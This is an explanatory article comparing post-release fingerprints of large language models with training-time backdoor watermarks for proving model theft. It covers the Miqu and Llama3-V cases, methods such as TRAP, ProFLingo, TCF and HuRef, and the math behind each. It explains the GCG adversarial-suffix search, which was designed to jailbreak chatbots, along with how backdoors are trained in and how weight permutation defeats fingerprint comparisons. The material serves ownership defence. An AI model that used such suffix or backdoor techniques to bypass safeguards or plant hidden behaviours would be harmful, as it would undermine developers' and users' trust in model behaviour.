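# Post-release model fingerprints and training-time backdoor watermarks: what each requires of the owner and what each changes in the model

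## What problem do the two kinds of mark solve?

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Training the weights takes a great deal of data, computing power and expertise, but copying the file is easy. Anyone who has the file can run the model, sell access to it, or fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data) and release the result under a new name.

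Researchers have proposed two kinds of mark that would let a model's original developer, the owner, show that another model came from it. To make a post-release fingerprint, the owner records some behaviour or feature that already distinguishes the finished model, without changing its weights. To add a backdoor watermark, the owner trains the model before release to give a secret response to a secret input, the trigger.

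Owners lose control of model weights in two main ways, which *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) treats as the field's basic scenarios. In the first, a private model leaks through a careless employee or a cyberattack. In the second, the owner publishes the weights under a licence that, for example, forbids commercial use or requires attribution, and someone ignores the terms. Well-documented cases of both occurred in 2024.

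### Two cases from 2024

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing model files. People who tried it noticed that it performed unusually well and used the same prompt format as the models of Mistral, a French AI company. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning compressed by storing each weight less precisely. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. Mensch did not ask for a takedown. The file history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* still shows his edit to the model's page, titled "Might consider attribution". By that time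 someone had already posted an unquantised version, so altered copies were circulating within days.

Mensch's statement gave no details about the watermark. In VentureBeat's account, the prompt format and the owner's admission identified the model, and the watermark played no part.

The second case, which took more investigation, began at the end of May 2024, when a team with members at Stanford University promoted Llama3-V, a model for images and text, claiming that $500 of training was enough to surpass OpenAI's GPT-4V. In a public thread on Hugging Face, the user pzc163 accused the project of theft, pointing out that, apart from renamed variables, its code and configuration matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

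The MiniCPM team replied in the same thread with tests of its own. It renamed the parameters in Llama3-V's weights and loaded them into MiniCPM's code, and the model ran correctly. It then tested an ability it had never announced, which was reading characters that scribes wrote on bamboo strips during China's Warring States period. The team had labelled the training images itself and had not published them. On 1,000 such images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer 87% of the time, while the other pairs of models in the test never agreed. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM made 194, and 182 of these overlapped. Two of Llama3-V's authors apologised in early June and said they would withdraw the model, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024).

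Researchers now cite the episode as a success for fingerprinting. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, that fingerprinting revealed the plagiarism, and Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, credit black-box fingerprinting in particular. That seems a little generous, since suspicion began with the code and the investigators had the weights. Still, the bamboo test is a good example of a post-release fingerprint. Nobody had trained that ability into MiniCPM in order to catch copies, and the comparison needed only images and answers, so the team could have run it against a service that kept its weights hidden.

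### What the owner can see and what the host controls

An owner has white-box access to a suspect model when they can inspect its weights and internal states, as was possible in both 2024 cases. With black-box access, the owner can only send queries and read the answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. Black-box access is the harder situation, and most of the research on secret queries addresses it.

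Even a hosted service can accidentally reveal which model it uses. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor confirmed that its new Composer 2 model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. The launch announcement had not mentioned this, but a developer had found the model's identifier in plain text by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy server, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. If a host renames the identifier, the owner has only the model's answers to examine.

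Nasery and colleagues set out a threat model, which is a statement of what each party can do. The host, the party that runs the suspect model, has a full copy of the weights and can study or change them offline. It can also filter the queries that reach the model and alter the answers that leave it. It knows the published method the owner used to make the mark, but not the random choices that went into this particular one. It aims to keep giving paying users good answers while failing the owner's test. The researchers also assume that the host has no other model of equal quality. If it had one, the theft would have little point.

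The owner has complete access to its own model and some form of access to the suspect model. The owner also needs a reason to suspect someone. Shao and colleagues leave the search for that reason out of the technical problem, noting that the first hint may be as loose as a similar parameter count or similar performance.

The owner wants to establish that one model descends from another. A derivative is a model that someone made from the owner's weights by copying, fine-tuning, compressing or merging them with another model's weights, or by some combination of these. An independent model is one whose developer trained it without using those weights, however similar its answers may look. Distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", is harder to classify because a student trained from scratch on the teacher's answers may contain none of the teacher's weights. Shao and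 colleagues define descent as inheriting a substantial portion of the learned parameters, yet they include distillation among the modifications that a test should survive.

### Scoring a test

Most tests produce a score that is higher the more closely a model resembles the owner's. Suppose an owner runs a test on seven models whose history is known. Three derivatives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four independent models score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the owner accuses every model above 0.5, they catch two of the three derivatives but also accuse one of the four independent models. The false positive rate is the share of independent models wrongly identified as derivatives, here 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 reduces this rate to zero and still catches the same two derivatives.

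The AUC (area under the curve) measures the test's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores above a randomly chosen independent model. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 possible pairs, and the derivative scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

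When an owner makes an accusation, the false positive rate matters more than the AUC. An owner who screened 1,000 independent models at a false positive rate of 1% would accuse about ten innocent developers. Methods can also rank differently by AUC than by the share of derivatives they catch at a fixed false positive rate. Shao and colleagues tested eight post-release fingerprinting methods on 149 models. One of them, TRAP, is a targeted fingerprint, in which the owner prepares special queries and records the answer each should draw. TRAP had an AUC of 0.71, against 0.65 for a method that compares ordinary answers statistically. But at a false positive rate of 1%, TRAP caught 23% of the derivatives and the statistical method caught 36%.

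All the black-box methods in that benchmark had an AUC below 0.72, while two methods that read the weights directly exceeded 0.99. A simple comparison of weights can fail, though. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) measured the average distance between the weights of Llama 2 7B and those of other models with the same architecture. Three unrelated models were at distances of 115 to 145. Ten of eleven derivatives were closer, some by a factor of a hundred, but the eleventh, Llemma, was at 189, more distant than the unrelated models, because further training had changed its weights so much. The methods that did well in the later benchmark use statistics of the weights that change less under such training.

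### Finding a mark and training one in

The two methods differ in when the owner acts and in whether the model's weights change. For a post-release fingerprint, the owner computes a record *F* = Extract(*M*) from the finished model *M* and keeps it. To test a suspect model *S*, the owner later runs Verify(*S*, *F*), which returns yes or no. For a backdoor watermark, the owner picks a secret signal *w*, produces a changed model *M*′ = Embed(*M*, *w*), and releases *M*′ instead of *M*. The owner can later check a suspect model for *w*.

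The first procedure leaves the weights of *M* exactly as they were. The word "mark" can mislead here, because the mark is a record in the owner's files, such as a list of queries and answers, rather than something added to the model. The owner can make this record the day before release or two years later, when a suspicious service first appears. The owner can also make one for a model that leaked before anyone had thought about protection.

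The owner has to embed a backdoor watermark before it shares the weights. If Mistral had shipped its early-access model without a watermark, it could have added one to its next model, but not to the copies people had already downloaded from Hugging Face. The advantage is that the owner chooses the signal, rather than relying on the finished model to have some peculiarity that no other model shares.

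### One technique under two names

These names are not standard, and *Instructional Fingerprinting* is the best example of the confusion. In the method it describes, the owner trains the model to answer certain secret prompts with a fixed reply, then publishes the trained version. The paper calls this an instruction backdoor, and despite the title, it is a backdoor watermark. The paper avoids the word "watermark" because much of the work on watermarking language models concerned a model's output, and it says in a footnote that earlier researchers had "abused" the term by using it for backdoors.

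Survey authors have since disagreed about what "fingerprinting" covers. Xu and colleagues observe that the term once meant only methods that leave the model unchanged, but they accept the broader use and divide fingerprints into "intrinsic" and "invasive" ones. Shao and colleagues keep the narrow meaning and class any embedded "fingerprint" as a watermark. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, and complain that the same trigger mechanism is called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another.

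Papers from the summer of 2026 still disagree on terminology. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) contrasts "injected" with "intrinsic" fingerprints and reserves "watermarking" for generated text. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) classifies backdoor methods as "intrusive fingerprinting" but describes the earliest of them as backdoor watermarking.

This dispute is mostly about labels, since nobody disagrees about what happens to the weights, but it can still mislead readers. The claim that fingerprinting does not affect a model's performance is true by definition for post-release fingerprints, but it has to be tested for backdoor watermarks.

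### Watermarks on text

Text watermarking, the most familiar kind of AI watermarking, solves a different problem. It marks the text a model generates so that someone who finds a passage can check whether a given model helped write it.

Anthropic adopted such a system for its Claude models in 2026 to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, and that a random number normally settles the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words settle it instead. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can check whether the words fit the choices the key would have produced, with more confidence for longer passages. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. According to Anthropic's *How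 Claude marks AI-generated content*, by early December 2026 the watermark covered Claude models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, and detection was in private preview for regulators, researchers, media organisations and some others.

A watermark of this kind would be of little use against a thief. It changes the source of randomness used to pick each word, so a host running stolen weights could remove the pattern by using an ordinary random number generator instead. Anthropic presents it only as a test of whether Claude was likely involved in producing a piece of text.

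The distinction is not always clear. Nasery and colleagues describe methods that train a statistical pattern into a model's answers on certain subjects, such as medicine, so that the owner can identify the model by its text. Mensch's one-word description of miqu, "watermarked", would fit either kind.

### What to compare

Five properties determine which of the two methods suits an owner. The first is what each method requires: access, computing power, timing, and secrets to keep. The second is its effect on the model released to the public. The third is durability, the chance that the mark still works after fine-tuning, compression, merging and routine deployment. The fourth is detectability, or whether the host can recognise the test and evade it. The fifth is strength of proof, or how far a match rules out coincidence, error or a false claim by the owner.

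The research literature has a similar list, but its labels also change meaning between papers. Xu and colleagues use "reliability" mainly for the requirement that unrelated models should not match. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* uses it for a low risk that a publisher falsely claims someone else's model. Nasery and colleagues note that other researchers use it for how often the test succeeds on a true copy. Two papers that both report high reliability may therefore have measured different things.

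## How is a released model fingerprinted without changing its weights?

Post-release fingerprinting began with image classifiers, models that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. Researchers had found that a tiny change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong label. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. These pictures can help identify copies of a classifier because a picture that fools the original tends to fool its copies too, while a separately trained classifier may still label it correctly.

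Suppose a simplified classifier computes a number between 0 and 1 for each picture and answers "dog" if the number is above 0.50 and "cat" otherwise. Someone copies it and fine-tunes the copy, which moves the cut-off to 0.51. A competitor trains a classifier from scratch, and its cut-off ends up at 0.44. A clear photograph of a dog, at 0.90, gets the same answer from all three, so it can't help the owner distinguish the copy from the competitor's model. A picture at 0.47 gets "cat" from the original and the copy but "dog" from the competitor, so the owner can use it as a fingerprint. A picture at 0.505 would be a bad choice, because the fine-tuning alone changes its label. Real classifiers draw their boundaries through spaces with thousands of dimensions, but the owner still needs a picture close enough to the boundary that independent models label it differently, and far enough away that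 modified copies label it the same.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) name several earlier methods of this kind in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*. One is IPGuard (2021), which takes its fingerprints from the classification boundary. Another 2021 method uses "conferrable" adversarial examples, which carry over from a model to its copies but not to independent models.

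Language models are harder to fingerprint this way than image classifiers. The owner can change an image by tiny amounts, but a prompt consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) with nothing halfway between them. The host also usually places the user's text inside a prompt template, whose instructions the owner cannot see. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, whereas a classifier picks from a short list of labels. The meaning of a prompt can also lead unrelated models to the same answer. If a prompt hints that the sun rises in the north, any capable model might answer "north", and the owner would learn nothing about where the model came from.

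### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most targeted fingerprints for language models depend on a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to find text strings that make chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. The same search can find strings that make a model more likely to give a chosen answer to a harmless question.

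The owner chooses a target answer and a prompt containing filler tokens, then runs a search that may replace those tokens. The search tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target answer. The loss is zero when the target is certain. The target's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if a target has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02.

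Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every replaceable position. This gives one number for each token in the model's vocabulary, estimating how the loss would change if that token took the position.
2. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens whose estimates promise the largest fall in the loss.
3. Draw a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, and run the model on each resulting prompt to measure its actual loss.
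4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and start the next round from the new prompt.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a whole token is a large one. The estimates are good enough to find promising candidates but too rough to identify the best one. With 20 replaceable positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, shortlisting 256 tokens at each position reduces the possible single swaps from 640,000 to 5,120, of which the search might test 512 in a round.

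GCG closely resembles an older method, AutoPrompt, but AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG considers every position at once. Zou and colleagues found that GCG performed much better with the same number of tests.

Only someone with the weights can compute the gradient, so the owner runs the search on its own model. The finished prompt is ordinary text, so the owner can send it to any service that accepts text.

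### TRAP: a number chosen in advance

In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) first considered the simpler approach of asking models for a random number and recording their usual answers. They asked several models for a random four-digit string and collected 10,000 answers from each. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B answered "1234" every time, so it could not distinguish them. Llama-2-13B-chat always answered "4529", which looked more promising, but it gave other numbers when the researchers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a host gives a model.

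TRAP finds a prompt suffix that makes the model give an answer the owner chose in advance. The owner picks a random number, say 314, and adds a 20-token suffix to a request for a random three-digit string. GCG then searches for suffix tokens that make the model reply, "Sure, here is a random string of 3 digits: 314". To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the prompt and checks whether the digits in the reply match the chosen number.

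Asking for a random number works well because the question has no correct answer, so shared knowledge should not lead two independent models to 314. If an independent model chose evenly among all three-digit strings, it would match once in 1,000 attempts, and with five digits once in 100,000. But it is harder to make a model produce a longer number, so the owner gets fewer accidental matches at the expense of some reliability on true copies. The "1234" answers show that models do not choose evenly, so the owner has to test the finished prompts on other models instead of relying on these odds.

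When Gubri and colleagues ran GCG without restrictions, the suffixes it produced contained the answer, either as digits or in forms such as "thirty-one", "XIV" or the French "quatorze", so other models could read it too. Banning digits was not enough. One suffix optimized for Llama-2-7B-chat contained "forty", "seven", "ones" and "XIII", and it consistently led Guanaco-13B to give the target answer, 4713. The researchers therefore excluded Roman numerals and a list of 445 words, including numbers in six languages, days, months and shapes such as "triangle". The resulting suffixes look like gibberish and work through quirks of the one model used in the search.

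Gubri and colleagues deliberately make the suffix depend on these quirks. Zou and colleagues wanted suffixes that would work widely, so they fitted them to several models and stopped after 500 rounds. TRAP fits each suffix to one model, continues for 1,500 rounds, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. This suits Gubri and colleagues' goal of deciding whether a service runs exactly the owner's model. It is less suitable for finding derivatives, since fine-tuning may disturb the quirks.

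### ProFLingo: a wrong answer to an easy question

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed *ProFLingo* from the start to identify derivatives of the owner's model. Each query consists of a 32-token prefix, the words "simply answer:" and a question that almost any model can answer, such as where the sun rises. The prefix makes the owner's model answer wrongly, in this case "north". An independent model should still say "east", because it learned the same fact from its own training data. ProFLingo thus relies on common knowledge to make a coincidental match unlikely, whereas TRAP relies on the large number of possible numeric answers.

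This works only if the prefix does not suggest the wrong answer through its meaning. Jin and colleagues build it only from tokens that represent parts of words, and they forbid the target's keyword. The prefix they found for Llama-2-7b begins "igoavenquestciones". It also contains "nort", which is close to the forbidden keyword, but the researchers judge that too little meaning remains to mislead other models. They also require that the prefix produce the same token sequence after the tokenizer converts it to text and back. Otherwise, the owner could find a sequence of tokens that no typed message would reproduce.

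ProFLingo's search is similar to GCG. In each round, it tests 16 replacement tokens at every position, drawn from the 128 most promising. GCG then makes a single swap, whereas ProFLingo makes the best swap and keeps adding the next best at other positions until one makes the loss worse, then undoes that last swap.

Jin and colleagues also address the hidden prompt template by adding up the loss over two templates. One introduces a conversation with a helpful assistant, and the other presents a task with a heading for the response. A prefix that depends on the exact wording of one template will do badly on the other, so the search favours prefixes that work with both. They hope these prefixes will also work with a template the owner has never seen.

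The score is the target response rate, the share of 50 questions to which the suspect model gives the chosen wrong answer. The owner compares it with the rates of models known to be unrelated. A person judges each reply. For example, "North." counts as a match, but a reply that the sun rises over the Atlantic Ocean to the north does not. The judge can accept a rephrased answer, so Wu and colleagues are a little unfair when they criticise ProFLingo for relying on matches of the full text, which fail when a model rephrases. But a host could dispute the judge's decisions, and a test that needs no human judgement would be easier to defend.

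### RoFL: the model's own response to nonsense

In TRAP and ProFLingo, the owner chooses an answer and then searches for a prompt that produces it. RoFL, since renamed *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025), starts with the prompt. The owner picks the first few tokens at random and has the model add the rest, choosing each from among the least likely tokens. This produces a prompt that users are very unlikely to type. The owner then records the model's response, taking the most likely token at every step so that the response doesn't depend on random sampling.

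The owner now has a prompt and the unchanged model's answer to it. That answer may be fragile because another token may have been almost as likely at some step, so the owner uses GCG to adjust the prompt and make the answer more probable. The model already gave this answer to the original prompt, so the search only has to strengthen an existing tendency.

To prepare for changes to the model, the owner makes several derivatives of it and searches for a fingerprint on all of them together, under several system prompts. The search maximises the sum of the response's log-probabilities over every combination of derivative and system prompt. This extends the idea behind ProFLingo's two templates to the weights. Tsai and colleagues also repeat the search, with 20 trials in their experiments, and accept a fingerprint only if it succeeds in several independent runs.

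They chose strange prompts for a theoretical reason. Fine-tuning data consists mostly of ordinary language, so it should have little effect on how a model responds to nonsense. They support this with a bound on Δ, the change in the log-probability of the recorded response after one step of fine-tuning:

Δ ≤ η*G*² [ρ + (1 − ρ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / *n*)], plus a term of order η².

Here η is the size of the training step, *G* is an upper limit on the length of any gradient, ρ is the share of fine-tuning prompts as strange as the fingerprint, *n* is the number of training examples in the step, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The factor η*G*² is roughly the largest change one step could cause. If one prompt in 1,000 is strange, the step uses 1,000 examples and δ is 5%, the expression in brackets is about 0.09, so the step can cause at most about 9% of that change.

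This argument supports RoFL's choice of prompts, but only experiments can show how long the responses last. Almost all of that 9% comes from the second term, which covers ordinary prompts. The derivation assumes that their effects on the fingerprint point in different directions and average out to nearly zero, so the bound no longer applies if a fine-tuning set pushes consistently in one direction. The bound also covers only a single step, whereas fine-tuning often takes thousands.

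### Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting (TCF), which replaces free-form answers with multiple choice. Each question ends with an instruction to reply with one capital letter (A, B, C or D). A simple program reads the letter, and any unclear reply counts as a failure, so no person has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

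The questions come from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. In the main experiments, each model has 20 fingerprints, with five questions each from chemistry, engineering, health and physics. The owner adds a short piece of text, called the perturbation, that changes the model's normal answer to a chosen target. "Counterfactual" refers to the model giving an answer that it would not have given without the added text.

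A prompt that produces the answer C is not enough. If the model was already inclined to say C, other models may be too. The owner therefore needs to know how unlikely the target was before the perturbation as well as how likely it is afterwards. TCF measures both with log-odds. If *q* is the probability that the model gives the target answer, then

*L* = ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

A probability of 50% gives *L* = 0, higher probabilities give positive values, and lower ones give negative values. The scale is symmetrical, so that 95% gives 2.94 and 5% gives −2.94. The quality of a fingerprint, which the researchers call the source-model counterfactual margin, is the smaller of two numbers:

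Γ = min(*L* with the perturbation, −*L* without it).

The first number is large when the target is likely after the perturbation, and the second is large when the target was unlikely before it. Because Γ is the smaller of the two, a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. The owner sets the lowest acceptable margin in advance. A margin of 2 means the target's probability is at most 11.9% before the perturbation and at least 88.1% after it. For a margin of 3, the limits are 4.7% and 95.3%.

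One of the questions Wu and colleagues used was which type of mineral varies in colour. The invented probabilities below show how the method would treat this question.

| Answer | Probability before | Log-odds before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pseudochromatic | 9% | −2.31 | 1% |
| B. Allochromatic | 82% | 1.52 | 3% |
| C. Idiochromatic | 3% | −3.48 | 95% |
| D. Iridescence | 6% | −2.75 | 1% |

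The model's normal answer is B. With a required margin of 2, the target answer must have log-odds of −2 or lower before the perturbation, and A, C and D all qualify. The owner picks C, the least likely of the three. If no answer had qualified, the owner would have discarded the question.

GCG now searches for a perturbation that makes C likely. In the main experiments, the perturbation is 20 tokens long and the search runs for up to 200 rounds. The search stops as soon as the loss, −ln *q*, is at most ln(1 + *e*^(−Γ)), where *q* is the probability of C and Γ is the required margin. For a margin of 2, the limit is 0.127, so C must have a probability of at least 88.1%. If successive rounds raise the probability of C to 41%, 80% and 95%, the search continues at 80%, where the loss is 0.223, and stops at 95%, where the loss is 0.051.

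The log-odds of C were −3.48 before the perturbation and are now 2.94. The margin is the smaller of the two absolute values, 2.94, so the fingerprint passes. If the owner had required a margin of 3, the limit on the loss would have been 0.049 and the search would have had to continue. If C's probability had started at 30% instead of 3%, the margin would have been only 0.85, even with the same final probability of 95%.

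During the search, the owner estimates *q* from the probability of the next letter, because GCG needs a quantity with a gradient. The model's actual replies may not match this estimate, so the owner recalculates the margin from parsed replies before accepting the prompt. Wu and colleagues also suggest testing each prompt on the source model several times and keeping only those that produce the target reliably, with a minimum success rate between 80% and 95%.

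To test a suspect model, the owner sends all the prompts and calculates target accuracy, the share of replies that match the recorded targets. A suspect that gave the target letter for 13 of 20 prompts would score 0.65. The owner flags the suspect if the score reaches a threshold fixed in advance. One match is much weaker evidence here than in TRAP, because if the added text made a model pick at random among four letters, it would still match a quarter of the time. TCF therefore needs a set of questions.

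A stronger effect on the owner's model should survive more fine-tuning, but Wu and colleagues found that the strongest perturbations also begin to work on independent models. They therefore stop the search early and look for a middle range. Their theory sets a limit on each risk, measured in log-odds. ε_D is how far the target's log-odds may fall in a derivative, and ε_I is how far an independent model's log-odds for the target, with the perturbation, may rise above the source model's log-odds without it. In the mineral example, a derivative that lost 1 unit would still choose C with a probability of 87%, and an independent model that gained 2 units would choose it with a probability of 19%. The theory guarantees a gap between the two groups, on average, whenever 2Γ is greater than ε_D + ε_I.

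That result is correct but explains little, because it depends on allowances that an owner cannot know for an unfamiliar suspect model. On the models that Wu and colleagues used to illustrate the theory, allowances of about 2.97 and 3.98 covered 90% of cases. The guarantee would then need a margin above 3.48, or a target probability of about 97% after the perturbation. Smaller margins may still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The evidence for them has to come from tests on known models.

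### TOPF: which model would have written this?

All of these methods test whether a suspect model reproduces a particular answer. But models usually choose their words partly at random, and a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, has many chances to diverge from that answer. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) proposed Token-Level Probability Fingerprinting (TOPF), a general comparison of behaviour that uses no target answers and works with any text the suspect model writes.

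The owner cannot see the suspect model's probabilities, but can run the suspect's text through the source model and calculate the probability it assigns to each token. If the suspect is derived from the source model, these probabilities should be high, even when the two models would have generated different sentences.

Gubri and colleagues had compared TRAP with a simpler version of this idea. They measured perplexity, a single number that summarises how unlikely a text is under a model. Some text, such as a worked sum or a standard piece of code, has low perplexity under every model, whoever wrote it. TOPF therefore also uses reference models, which are open models unrelated to the source. It relies less on whether the text is likely under the source model than on whether it is likelier there than under the reference models, and at which points in the text.

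To prepare the test, the owner has the source model and three reference models each answer a pool of public prompts on logic, code and mathematics. All four models then assign a probability to each token in every answer. For instance, the source model might give the word "hence" in one answer a probability of 30%, and the reference models might give it 4%, 6% and 2%. The owner puts the logarithms of these probabilities in a table with one row per model and one column per token, then pads or cuts the table to a fixed length.

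A small neural network, the encoder, converts each table into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The owner trains it to produce similar vectors for answers from the same model and dissimilar vectors for answers from different models. Each model's centre is the average of the vectors for all its answers. The owner's record consists of the prompts, the encoder and the four centres.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it a small random selection of the prompts, scores its answers under the same four models, and averages the resulting vectors. The owner then measures the cosine similarity between this average and each centre, a number that is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The final score is the similarity to the source model's centre multiplied by that centre's share of the total similarity after an exponential function has exaggerated the differences between centres.

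Suppose the suspect has a similarity of 0.9 to the source model and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the reference models. If the exaggeration setting is 5, the source model's share is *e*^4.5 / (*e*^4.5 + *e*^2.5 + *e*^2 + *e*^1.5), or 0.79, and the score is 0.79 × 0.9 = 0.71. Another suspect has a similarity of 0.5 to the source model and 0.45, 0.4 and 0.4 to the reference models. The source model is again the closest, but its share is only 0.33 and the score is 0.17.

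The second suspect shows the main difficulty with a relative test, which is that some model is always closest. If a suspect descends from a fifth model that the owner did not include, the source model may be closest only because the true parent is missing. Multiplying by the similarity itself reduces this risk, because a suspect far from every centre gets a low score. It does not remove the risk, and the result still depends on the choice of reference models.

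### HuRef and fingerprints in the weights

With white-box access, the owner can compare the models' weights instead of their text. Heavy further training can make a simple measure of the distance between weights misleading, as happened with Llemma. A thief can also defeat such a measure without any training, by reordering and rescaling the weights in ways that don't affect the model's outputs, according to *FNF* (2026).

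The order of a model's internal units is arbitrary, so a thief can rearrange them without changing how the model behaves. Suppose one unit in the middle of a network has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, while another has an incoming weight of 5 and an outgoing weight of 1. Swapping the two units changes the incoming weights from (2, 5) to (5, 2) and the outgoing weights from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Every connection is still there, but a position-by-position comparison would find that all four weights had changed.

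HuRef, a method from 2023, avoids this problem by multiplying weight matrices together before comparing them. In the example, the product of the incoming and outgoing weights is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. After the swap it is 5 × 1 + 2 × 3, which is also 11, because the product sums contributions from all the units and their order doesn't affect the sum. Some rescaling also cancels out. If the thief doubles the first incoming weight and halves the matching outgoing weight, the product is 4 × 1.5 + 5 × 1, which is still 11.

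A thief can also reorder the features that run through the whole model, from the representation of each input token to the final output. *SELF* (2025) sets out the necessary changes. Let *E* be the matrix that holds the token representations, or embeddings, and let *W*_Q and *W*_K be two of the matrices that determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier token. A reordering is a matrix *P* with a single 1 in every row and column and 0 everywhere else. The thief replaces *E* with *EP*ᵀ, *W*_Q with *PW*_Q and *W*_K with *PW*_K, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. When the model multiplies the embeddings by the first attention matrix, it gets

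(*EP*ᵀ)(*PW*_Q) = *E*(*P*ᵀ*P*)*W*_Q = *EW*_Q,

because *P*ᵀ undoes *P*. The same happens with *W*_K, so the longer product *EW*_Q*W*_Kᵀ*E*ᵀ is identical before and after the disguise. In the experiment in *SELF*, a reordering of this kind altered the attention weights substantially but changed the model's raw output scores by only about 0.00008. In exact arithmetic the difference would be zero.

HuRef takes such invariant products from the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. According to Xu and colleagues, the method then converts the products into a vector and feeds it to an image generator, so related models should produce pictures that look alike to a person. The pictures make the result easier to present, but the evidence that two models are related comes from the products.

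Other white-box methods use different quantities that reordering does not change. *SELF* uses singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches space, whatever the order of its rows and columns. REEF gives two models the same inputs and compares their internal states with a measure that ignores feature order. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) gives the same explanation for why HuRef's and REEF's measures withstand reordering while direct comparison of the weights does not.

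All of these calculations need numbers from inside the suspect model. HuRef's products combine entire matrices, so the owner cannot compute them from a service that returns only text. HuRef includes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that would let a host show that it had calculated its fingerprint correctly without revealing its weights. But the host would have to agree to run the calculation, and a host hiding a stolen model has good reason to refuse.

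## How does training put a backdoor watermark into a model?

The term "backdoor" comes from computer security. An attacker who can interfere with a model's training can make it behave normally except on a secret kind of input, where it does what the attacker wants. Some early watermarks for neural networks hid a message in the weights, so an owner needed white-box access to read it. In 2018, two groups working on image classifiers proposed that owners put backdoors in their own models instead, because queries alone are enough to test for one.

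### Wrong labels for abstract pictures

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images and randomly gave each one a label the classifier already used, such as "automobile". They then trained the classifier on these images together with its ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the 100 images and counts how often the model returns the assigned labels.

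Abstract images have no correct label, so an independently trained classifier should match the owner's chosen labels only by chance. An unmarked classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave the chosen label to 7 of the 100 images, about as many as guessing would produce. One trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, matched 1. The marked classifiers gave the chosen label to all 100 images in both cases. The researchers picked the images and labels at random, so revealing a few of them gives no information about the rest.

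In the same year, *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Molloy, Zhang and colleagues at IBM, 2018) proposed a similar method that used several types of trigger image.

Neural networks have many more weights than their task requires, which is the "weakness" in the first paper's title. This spare capacity lets a network memorise a hundred arbitrary labels while still learning to recognise cats and lorries. Adi and colleagues used it to install a backdoor that serves as a watermark, as attackers had earlier used it to install harmful backdoors.

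Training of this kind minimises a combined loss:

*L* = *L*_task + λ*L*_trigger.

*L*_task is the average loss on ordinary examples and *L*_trigger is the average loss on the triggers. Both are negative log-probabilities of the desired answer, as in GCG. Unlike GCG, which changes the prompt, watermark training changes the weights and keeps the triggers fixed.

The weight λ sets how much harm to the ordinary task the owner will accept for a stronger mark. Suppose a training step would lower the trigger loss by 0.5 but raise the task loss by 0.1. The step reduces the combined loss only if λ is above 0.2. If λ is smaller, training avoids such steps, and the model may learn the triggers slowly or not at all. Raising λ makes the model learn them quickly, but it may then perform worse on the ordinary task.

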